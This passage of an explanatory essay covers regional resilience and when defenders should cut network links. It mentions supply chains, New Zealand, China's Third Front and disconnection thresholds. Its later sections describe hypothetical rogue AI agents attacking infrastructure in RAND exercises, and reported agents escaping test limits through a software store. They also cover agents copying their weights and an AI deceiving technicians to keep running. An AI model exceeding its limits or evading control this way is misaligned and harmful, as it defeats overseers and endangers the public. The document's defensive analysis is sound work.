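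Working on paper kept Irish hospitals open, but it was slower and riskier than using computers. It also requires recent printouts, because staff can write new notes by hand but can't look up a patient's allergies on a computer that won't start.

#### What the records leave out

Some knowledge exists only in people's heads. The United States last made Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads, in the 1980s, and tried to make more in the 2000s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that nearly all the experts had retired or left. Fixing the problem cost $69 million.

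Better records might not have been enough. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the material depended on an impurity in one of its ingredients. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, and the new factory had removed it. An isolated region that tries to make a product from old drawings could have the same problem, with no supplier to ask.

### Tracing a water pump back to its materials

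Factories could help a region hold out longer by raising local output, but each factory needs inputs of its own. A town's water pump is fairly simple, and a good local workshop could make or repair much of it.

| Part | What the workshop could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Casing, impeller and shaft | Cast and machine new ones | Scrap iron, steel bar, a furnace and a lathe |
| Seal around the shaft | Fit an older type made of packed fibre | Packing material and regular adjustment |
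| Electric motor | Rewind it | Insulated copper wire |
| Bearings | Clean and grease them | New ones of very hard, precisely ground steel |
| Speed drive and controller | Swap circuit boards, or bypass them | Chips and software |

The chips are the hardest part to make. A pump controller can use old chip designs, but even an old chip takes hundreds of steps to make. A chip factory needs extremely pure silicon, special gases, light-sensitive chemicals and lithography machines, which print the circuits. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for those machines, has about 5,000 suppliers.

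Machine tools pose the same problem. A modern lathe needs chips for its controller, and the machine that grinds bearings needs precise bearings itself. An isolated region could not make any of these things without already being able to make the others. An old hand-operated lathe needs no chips, but it helps only if someone has kept it and still knows how to use it.

Large countries face this too. A transformer has far fewer chips than a pump controller, but its core needs a special electrical steel. Power Magazine notes that even American manufacturers rely on foreign supplies of this steel, finished cores and copper wire.

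A town can often keep its water flowing after a pump's speed drive fails, without having to make new chips. An electrician connects the motor to a plain switch, so the pump runs either at full speed or not at all. This wastes electricity and requires a worker to watch the water level.

### New Zealand without trade

New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have studied how their country would cope if a nuclear war or another catastrophe ended trade. In a 2022 paper, they compared 38 island countries and ranked Australia and New Zealand among those most likely to keep feeding their people after a nuclear war darkened the sky.

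New Zealand is well supplied with food. Wilson, Boyd and Marnie Prickett calculated in 2023 that the country's main food exports contain 3.9 times the energy its population eats. If a severe nuclear winter cut production by 61 percent, those exports would still provide about 1.5 times the energy New Zealanders need.

Fuel is the weak point. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues found in 2024 that stored diesel would run out within weeks at normal use, or months under strict rationing. Farmers would then struggle to harvest food, even though the country has more than enough land to grow it.

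The researchers worked out how little diesel farming could manage with. They compared how much it would take each year to grow enough of a single food to feed the population in a normal climate:

| Food | Diesel needed each year |
|---|---|
| Wheat | 5.4 million litres |
| Potatoes | 12.3 million litres |
| Dairy | 38.7 million litres |

Growing wheat would take about one litre of fuel per person per year. The country could make this fuel itself from canola, an oilseed crop. The wheat would take up 24 percent of the land that now grows grain, and the canola another 1 to 7 percent. Local fuel production would then match the amount used in the fields, so fuel for growing wheat would no longer set a limit in the endurance formula.

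But the country would have to build the canola refinery before the crisis, because it might not be able to import the parts once the crisis begins. The calculation covers growing food, but not all the lorries, mills and shops that get it to people. Tractors also need imported tyres and spare parts.

In 2025 Boyd and Wilson studied Palmerston North, a city of about 90,000 people. They estimated that its gardens and parks could feed about a fifth of the population and that nearby farmland could feed the rest.

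These studies are calculations that New Zealand has never had to test. They also assume that the country's own equipment still works, but an embedded adversary could stop the milk-processing plants or the electricity grid even if the farms were undamaged. Planners can still use the studies' approach of starting from the minimum that people need and then looking for the cheapest missing input, which for New Zealand may be a modest canola refinery.

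### China's factories in the mountains

China made the largest attempt to build industry in a remote rear area. In 1964 its leaders feared war with the United States, which was escalating in Vietnam, and with the Soviet Union. Most Chinese factories were near the coast or in the north-east, within easy reach of both countries, so the government began building a second set of factories in the mountainous south-west and north-west, an area it called the Third Front.

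Naughton's *The Third Front* (1988) describes the aim of China's Third Front program as a huge, self-sufficient industrial base that would serve as a strategic reserve in a war. Fan and Zou's working paper *Industrialization from Scratch* (2017) uses the term "strategic depth" for the same goal. It cites an estimate that the region received about 40 percent of the country's industrial investment between 1964 and the mid-1970s. About 15 million people worked on the construction.

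Planners wanted the factories dispersed, hidden, close to mountains and, if necessary, inside caves. This made sense against bombers but hampered production. The No. 2 Auto Works spread its plant over several mountain valleys and made very few lorries there. A bearing factory in Gansu found its water was contaminated and had to bring in drinking water by lorry. In 1985, about two decades after the programme began, the Jiuquan steelworks produced 620,000 tonnes of pig iron but only 5,900 tonnes of steel.

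The Third Front also took some of the country's best workers and machines from places where they would have produced more. Naughton's *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* (2024) reports that many plants made nothing, while others assembled tiny batches almost by hand. Building the railway from Chengdu to Kunming killed 2,100 workers, and engineers later abandoned about a quarter of the line. Many factories eventually moved to the cities, including the No. 2 Auto Works, which went to Wuhan.

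The programme did benefit people in the region. Fan and Zou's *Industrialization from scratch* (2021) found that places with more Third Front industry had more private manufacturing later. In the paper's 2017 version, each extra percentage point of local employment in Third Front plants in 1985 was associated with an extra 2.1 points in private manufacturing in 2004. But Fan and Zou concluded that the programme probably made the country as a whole less efficient, because the same investment would have produced more elsewhere.

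The military benefit is harder to judge. Naughton argues that there never was one, and doubts that half-finished machinery plants would have mattered after a nuclear attack. Chinese defenders of the programme usually argue that it showed the country was ready for a long war. No invasion came, so the factories were never tested in the war they were built for, and nobody can prove whether they helped to deter one.

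Remote industry can be efficient. The Soviet Union's steelworks at Magnitogorsk, in the Urals, was also far from the western border, but it was in a region that had produced iron for centuries. Naughton notes that in the 1950s it was still the cheapest supplier of steel for the Moscow area, even after transport costs. The Soviet rear could support the war partly because it was a good place to make steel in peacetime.

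China is trying a version of the idea again. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership promised to develop a "strategic hinterland" and back-up plans for key industries, and some observers have called this a new Third Front, according to the South China Morning Post. The main concern this time seems to be economic pressure, especially American limits on technology exports.

A factory's choice of suppliers matters more against an embedded adversary than whether the factory is in a cave. The factories of the 1960s had no computer networks to infiltrate. A modern plant in the same valley would probably use the same controllers and software as one on the coast, so a single flaw or attack could disable both. Avoiding this common-mode failure would make the valley plant even more expensive.

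### A repair workshop or a whole economy?

A region that tried to make everything itself would face the costs of China's Third Front without China's size. Keeping existing machines running is a much smaller task.

Suppose the pumps at a water utility fail ten times a year, and it has five spares. Without repairs, the spares last six months. If a workshop can fix eight of every ten failed pumps, the utility loses only two a year, and the spares last

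5 / (10 − 8) = 2.5 years.

The workshop has made the stock last five times as long without making a single pump.

For some parts, storing spares is better than making them. If the utility has 24 pumps with two bearings each and replaces every bearing once in five years, it needs about ten a year. Fifty bearings would last five years and fit in a cupboard. A bearing factory would cost far more and still need special steel.

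Stocks and repair also support each other. A region might store chips, bearings, electrical steel and insulated wire, and make simpler parts such as shafts, casings and brackets itself. It would need foundry workers, machinists and electricians who do this work in normal times, so that they don't have to learn it from old drawings in a crisis. Finland's supply agency similarly says Ukraine's experience shows the value of decentralised solutions and the capacity to recover.

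After the American trade embargo of the early 1960s, Cuban mechanics kept 1950s American cars on the road for decades, often with engines from other countries and handmade parts. But those cars had no chips, and a mechanic can't make a new processor for a pump controller by hand.

The region therefore couldn't keep repairing its machines forever, and would eventually have to trade again or do without some of them. Still, two and a half years is long enough for many transformer orders to arrive, and far longer than any rebuild described so far.

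Spare parts can also carry the adversary, so the safest controllers, like the safest backups, are those acquired before the intrusion. Their software will be out of date, and some of their components may have aged. Before storing one, an engineer should load a clean program, run the controller on a test pump and write the date on the box.

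## When should a defender cut the links, and who loses more?

A region with full fuel tanks and clean spare controllers can survive a long disconnection, but someone has to decide whether an alarm justifies using up those reserves. They will often have to decide before they know whether the trouble is an attack or who is behind it.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of Robot Insurgency, a crisis game that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Fifty people, in groups of 11 to 14, played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Seventeen of them were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

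The game has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries suffer similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

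The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response needed in the second.

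The players therefore looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible, which RAND calls "no-regret" responses. They wanted to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating a data centre makes sense against any attacker, but the players would regret it if there had been no attack, because it would also cut off any hospital or bank that relies on the centre.

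In every run, players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk but doubted the government could. They didn't know which systems those were, so they used the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which covers much of the economy. Private companies own many of the machines, and foreign companies made some of them. Some players suggested building in physical shutdown switches, because an intruder might disable one that existed only in software. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications the government would need to organise a shutdown.

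Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Games like this reveal problems but do not predict outcomes. RAND decided in advance that the attacker would be a rogue AI and that it would already have spread around the world, so the exercises are no evidence that either is likely. RAND also invited many of the players because of their interest in AI, and gave them no live opponent. It doesn't count against the exercise that no such attack came in late 2025 or early 2026, when the game was set. The most useful finding is that players with experience in senior government posts wanted a list of what to unplug and didn't have one.

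### The American outages of November 2026

RAND's players knew from the start that they were dealing with an attack, but when several well-known systems failed within a week in November 2026, American officials first had to work out whether an attack was the cause. The table draws on The Rio Times' *Rubio Sees No Evidence of US Outage Hack* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Says US Is 'Not Under Systemic Attack'* (2026).

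| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and other office services | A software defect, exposed by changes in network traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications and radar | Too much data on an old network, with the root cause still under investigation |
| 16 November | United Airlines' internal systems | An internal technology problem |
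| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at other banks | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance |

The worst failure was at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. Instability affected 17 of its 22 main control centres, and all departures stopped for about four and three-quarter hours. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down*. The FAA's preliminary investigation found that the network had been receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. It identified two possible sources, a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas where a contractor was working on a new router.

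Attackers can also disable a network by sending it more traffic than it can handle. Someone who controlled that router could have produced the same symptoms, so engineers could not have ruled out an attack from the traffic alone. The FAA stopped departures as a precaution. It did not need to rule out an attack first, because a plane on the ground is safe in either case. Few services can stop so safely. A hospital, for example, has to keep treating patients while its engineers look for the cause.

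On 18 November, the director of national intelligence and the FBI's deputy director told Congress that they had no indication of an attack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was "98% confident" that America's adversaries were not responsible, according to Reuters' *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that Rob Karas of CISA compared recent network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found only a small increase. That suggests the week stood out more for which systems failed than for how many. But Karas gave no figures, and a count of outages doesn't measure how serious they were.

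Mullin had encouraged speculation about AI by telling Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry suspected "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* notes that the officials and companies involved have reported no evidence of malicious AI activity.

AI may have contributed in a more ordinary way, if defenders took down their own systems while using it to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites a Nextgov/FCW report in which two unnamed people linked most of the outages to efforts to patch vulnerabilities rapidly with AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also blamed faster patching.

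Some experts quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* found this plausible, but others said there was too little evidence to confirm it. Most of the explanations came from the organisations whose systems had failed. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought the timing was too coincidental and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account by 1 December. A week without signs of an attack is weak evidence against a patient intruder, since Volt Typhoon stayed hidden for years. Still, most organisations gave a specific, ordinary cause, and no published evidence points to an attack.

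Failures that coincide across several industries prove little by themselves. Suppose that one serious outage in 1,000 is an attack, and that a cluster of these failures is 20 times as likely during an attack as at other times. Seeing such a cluster raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2 percent. If investigators then find an administrator account that nobody recognises, and this is also 20 times as likely during an attack, the odds rise to 400:999, or about 29 percent.

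Faster patching makes the timing even weaker evidence. If hurried updates cause more clusters of accidental outages, a cluster might be only five times as likely during an attack as at other times. Seeing one would then raise the probability of an attack to just 0.5 percent.

### How likely does an attack have to be?

Whether a 2 percent chance of an attack justifies disconnection depends on what disconnection costs and how much harm it prevents. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *L* the loss if nobody responds, *s* the share of that loss that disconnection averts, and *C* the cost of disconnecting. Cutting the links is better than doing nothing when

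*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose disconnection costs 20 and a real attack costs 500, in any unit of money. Early action averts 80 percent of the harm, but late action averts only 20 percent. The break-even probabilities are

- early: 20 / (0.80 × 500) = 5 percent
- late: 20 / (0.20 × 500) = 20 percent.

An operator who can act early should therefore cut the links even when an attack is unlikely, although there will usually have been no attack to stop. If the chance of an attack is exactly 5 percent, 19 of every 20 disconnections would be false alarms. The 20 disconnections would cause total losses of 400, and the one that stopped a real attack would prevent a loss of 400.

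With these figures, staying connected in November was the right choice. Mullin's stated confidence implies a 2 percent chance of an attack, so cutting the links early would have averted an expected loss of 8 but caused a loss of 20. But he was speaking loosely, and he gave his figure five days after the FAA's failure. An operator facing a real attack would have had to decide with much less information.

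Waiting for better information can be a mistake, because disconnecting does less good the longer the operator waits. In this example, the operator learns more each hour, but the attack, if there is one, also does more of its damage.

| Hours since the alarm | Chance of an attack | Share of harm that disconnection averts | Expected loss averted | Worth a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 80% | 12 | No |
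| 2 | 8% | 60% | 24 | Yes |
| 6 | 15% | 20% | 15 | No |

An attack seems nearly twice as likely after six hours as after two, but by the six-hour mark disconnecting is no longer worthwhile, so an operator who waited for more certainty would have missed the only good time to do it.

Waiting does make sense in a narrow range of cases. Suppose investigators are sure to find the cause just in time for late action. If the operator cuts the links now, it pays 20, plus another 100 if the attack is real. If it waits, it pays nothing for a false alarm and 420 for a real attack, which is the late disconnection plus the 400 of harm it fails to avert. The two choices cost the same when

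20 + 100*p* = 420*p*,

or *p* = 6.25 percent. Between 5 and 6.25 percent, cutting the links now is better than never cutting them, but waiting for the answer is better still. Above 6.25 percent, the answer comes too late to be worth waiting for.

An operator has little influence over how likely an attack is, but it can make disconnection cheaper. If rehearsals reduce the cost from 20 to 10, the thresholds fall to 2.5 and 10 percent. It can also begin with a smaller step. If cutting off remote logins costs 2 and averts 40 percent of the harm, the break-even probability is

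2 / (0.40 × 500) = 1 percent.

The operator could then take that step at a 2 percent chance of an attack and keep its other links open while it investigated. This is a good reason to isolate a plant in stages.

All these figures are invented, and nobody could look up the real ones for a national attack. The share of harm averted is especially uncertain when the adversary is already inside, because hostile code may keep working without orders. If disconnection averts less than 4 percent of the harm (20 out of 500), the defender loses more by disconnecting than by staying connected, even when the attack is certain.

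An adversary could also cause false alarms deliberately. If it provoked ten disconnections, the defender would lose 200 and use up some of its fuel, and its staff would learn to distrust the eleventh alarm. Cutting only remote logins first limits this damage, because the defender would lose only 20 from ten unnecessary cuts.

An operator may not have time to do this arithmetic during an attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) summarised a May 2026 workshop of more than 400 people in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Some attendees warned that automated attacks and agent failures might unfold faster than people could react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An operator therefore has to choose its thresholds in advance and authorise someone on shift to act on them. It could let software cut the links automatically,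 but the automatic protection on Spain's grid made the 2025 blackout worse.

### Stopping agents where they run

When the intruder is an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions, the cheapest place to stop it is usually its developer's own system. Ending a test wastes some computing time but doesn't shut down a town's water. If stopping a test costs 1 and averts 90 percent of a loss of 500, it is worth doing when the chance of serious trouble is only

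1 / (0.90 × 500) ≈ 0.2 percent.

NIST, NSA and CISA published the American government's first guidance for such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, on 16 October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set.

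Before a test, developers should give agents only the access they need and block every network destination that isn't on an approved list. They should also restrict any channel through which an agent could copy its weights or run a model unmonitored. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find misconfigurations and flaws often. This advice covers weak points like the internal software store that OpenAI's agents escaped through in July.

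National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices for detecting an incident and responding to it. Developers should keep their monitoring tools out of the agents' reach and set traps that raise an alarm if an agent leaves its permitted area. If one does, they should

- shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents
- cancel any credentials the agents obtained
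- save the model's weights and logs, including actions that the system blocked
- rebuild whatever the agents may have altered
- notify the owners of other affected systems and make any reports to the government that the law requires.

Before restarting, defenders should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Pausing similar agents would have helped OpenAI in July, when another version of its main model kept running for days after the first alert.

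No developer has to follow any of this. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give it some force in court.

Ariel Parnes, a security company executive, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed (Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). The agencies tell developers to notify anyone affected, but a developer can't do that until it knows what its agents have done. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. A water company in the same position would get little help from advice written for AI developers. CISA has since issued guidance for defenders on containing intrusions by AI agents faster (Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment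 of agentic AI intrusions*).

Another objection is that the definition of a control incident leaves out agents that follow an attacker's orders, including orders hidden in material they read. According to a summary by Lebanon24, an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, replied that responders seldom know an agent's intent when an incident begins. They do have a record of which account it used and what it did. The RAND players had the same difficulty on a national scale.

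Responders can often act before they know whether the intruder is a spy or a runaway agent, because cancelling a stolen credential shuts out whoever holds it. This may also work better than unplugging a computer. Participants in NIST's workshop said that isolating a single machine might not stop an agent that can use several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

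### Who needs the network more?

When a defender cuts the links, a hostile state loses very little. Its hackers lose their access, but their own country keeps its electricity and internet, and the defender suffers nearly all the losses. A self-sustaining AI would lose more, because it would depend on much of the same infrastructure as the society it was attacking. No such AI is known to exist, so the comparison below is a projection.

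| What both need | If the AI loses it | If society loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance network links | Copies lose contact, but each can keep running | Payments, deliveries and remote controls fail where nobody has prepared |
| Data centres | It stops at every site that closes | Businesses and hospitals lose records, cloud services and their own AI tools |
| Electricity | It stops when backup power runs out | Water, heating and hospitals begin to fail |
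| New chips and spare parts | It slowly loses capacity | It slowly loses computers and controllers |
| Maintenance workers | Breakdowns accumulate | Breakdowns accumulate |

Disconnection alone is a poor way to deprive such an AI of computing power, because a copy inside a working data centre can keep running without outside links. But disconnecting would cut that copy off from the machines it had been attacking, which could be reason enough to do it.

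A general power cut would eventually stop the AI but would probably hurt people first. Many data centres keep enough diesel for a day or more, while the batteries at mobile phone sites can run out within hours. Waiting for the AI's chips to wear out would take even longer. If 6 percent of them failed each year and nobody replaced any, the AI would still have about 98.5 percent of them after three months.

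People have an advantage because they can choose what to shut down. If they know where the AI is, they can switch off one data centre and leave the hospital next door running. For now, an AI also needs people to repair cooling pumps and replace burnt-out parts. It would have to pay technicians, deceive them or depend on staff who don't know it is there. Once people have found it, they can refuse to do the work. An AI has less power to withhold what people need, unless they rely on it to run their services.

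That reliance is growing. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter reported at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. The survey left out companies that don't use AI, so agent use among all businesses is probably lower.

Jackson expects frequent AI accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Adding AI agents makes such systems less predictable and leaves less time to respond.

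In the threshold calculation, reliance on AI makes disconnection more expensive. Suppose a delivery company used to be able to cut its links at a cost of 20, but now uses cloud-based agents to plan routes and assign drivers, so the cost is 60. Its thresholds rise from 5 and 20 percent to

- early: 60 / (0.80 × 500) = 15 percent
- late: 60 / (0.20 × 500) = 60 percent.

The company would have to be much surer of an attack before disconnecting, and an adversary would have more time inside.

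Defenders rely on AI too. In every run of the RAND game, some players thought they would need AI to defend against AI attacks, and wanted a plan to keep developing it during the crisis. The October guidance recommends using models from a different family than the one involved in an incident to check facts about it. Karas, the CISA official who compared the outages, also described giving an AI a web application to take apart. It found a way to run its own commands on the target, and three testers with about 60 years of combined experience still couldn't work out how it had done so.

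A country that shut down all its data centres would cut off the intruder but also lose tools like these. Defenders could keep some models on disconnected hardware, but they would have to buy the hardware before the crisis and check that the models were safe to use.

### Why not switch off the whole internet?

Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers who reported on the Robot Insurgency game, examined the most drastic form of disconnection, a global internet shutdown, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, November 2025). He concluded that it would be impractical and would harm the defenders.

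The internet has no central off switch. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, many of which pass traffic to one another at more than a thousand exchange points around the world. Several hundred undersea cables link the continents. The owners of the exchange points and cables answer to different governments, some of which would doubt a warning or suspect a trick.

Suppose each of 1,000 exchange points had an independent 99 percent chance of closing when asked. On average ten would stay open, and the chance that all would close is

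0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004 percent,

or about 1 in 23,000. Closing them all still wouldn't be enough, because many networks also connect to each other directly or by satellite.

A partial shutdown could leave the defenders worse off than the AI. The countries that cooperated would lose their connections, while copies of the AI elsewhere kept theirs. Copies inside the disconnected countries could also keep running. Governments and engineers would lose much of their ability to coordinate, which they would need to find those copies and later to restore the network.

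A true global shutdown would also do far more economic damage than a national cut like Iran's, because it would take away domestic networks too. Iran's banks and shops had a domestic network for much of the time.

Vermeer evaluated global measures and excluded local isolation, so his conclusion isn't an argument against a waterworks cutting its own links. The waterworks doesn't need other organisations to agree, its staff can work out beforehand what will stop working, and they can reconnect when they are ready.

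### Riding out an attack or preventing it

A defender that can survive an attack has less need to cut its links at the first alarm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach for the United States. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. If governments expect the first country to build AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, they may take dangerous risks to get there first or to stop a rival.

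AGI Rideout mainly proposes that the United States make its AI industry and the systems around it more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to avoid disaster and keep its options open however the AI race develops. They don't intend the plan to win the race or slow it down.

Missiles that could survive a first strike helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A country that had them could still retaliate after an attack, so it had less reason to launch at the first radar warning, which might have been a false alarm.

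The same reasoning applies to network links. Suppose backup systems reduce the loss from an attack from 500 to 150. The early threshold for disconnecting then rises from 5 percent to

20 / (0.80 × 150) ≈ 17 percent.

The operator can afford to investigate an alarm that would previously have forced it to disconnect.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is less useful for an AI that no state controls. Cold War deterrence relied on each side's fear of retaliation, but a rogue AI would have no cities to protect and might not care about threats. Resilience would still limit the damage it could do.

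Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would defeat humanity, so governments must stop anyone from building one. If they are right about its abilities, disconnection might avert less than 4 percent of the harm and never be worth its cost, and any useful defence would have to come before the AI existed.

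Many of RAND's players came close to this view. They thought an effective response might be almost impossible once a rogue AI had spread as far as it had in the second turn. But they were reacting to a scenario RAND had written, and they still asked for stronger infrastructure, backup systems and a response plan.

A country that relied only on prevention would have nothing to fall back on if prevention failed. Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, and expect it to respond to crises as they come. Jackson thinks some AI accidents will happen whatever precautions people take. Even a complete halt to AI development wouldn't remove Volt Typhoon's hackers from American utilities.

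The disagreement is largely about how capable the adversary will be. If it could overcome every defence, a year's supply of fuel would only delay defeat. But hackers make mistakes, and most of the agents' recorded actions in July failed. A prepared operator has a reasonable chance of recovering from intruders like these. Preparation could do harm if it persuaded governments to accept riskier AI, but without it they would remain just as vulnerable to ordinary attacks and accidents.

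The two approaches overlap most at the AI developer. A developer that stops its agents from copying their own weights makes it harder for a self-sustaining AI to get started. Preventing the copying also takes far fewer resources than searching the world's data centres for copies afterwards.
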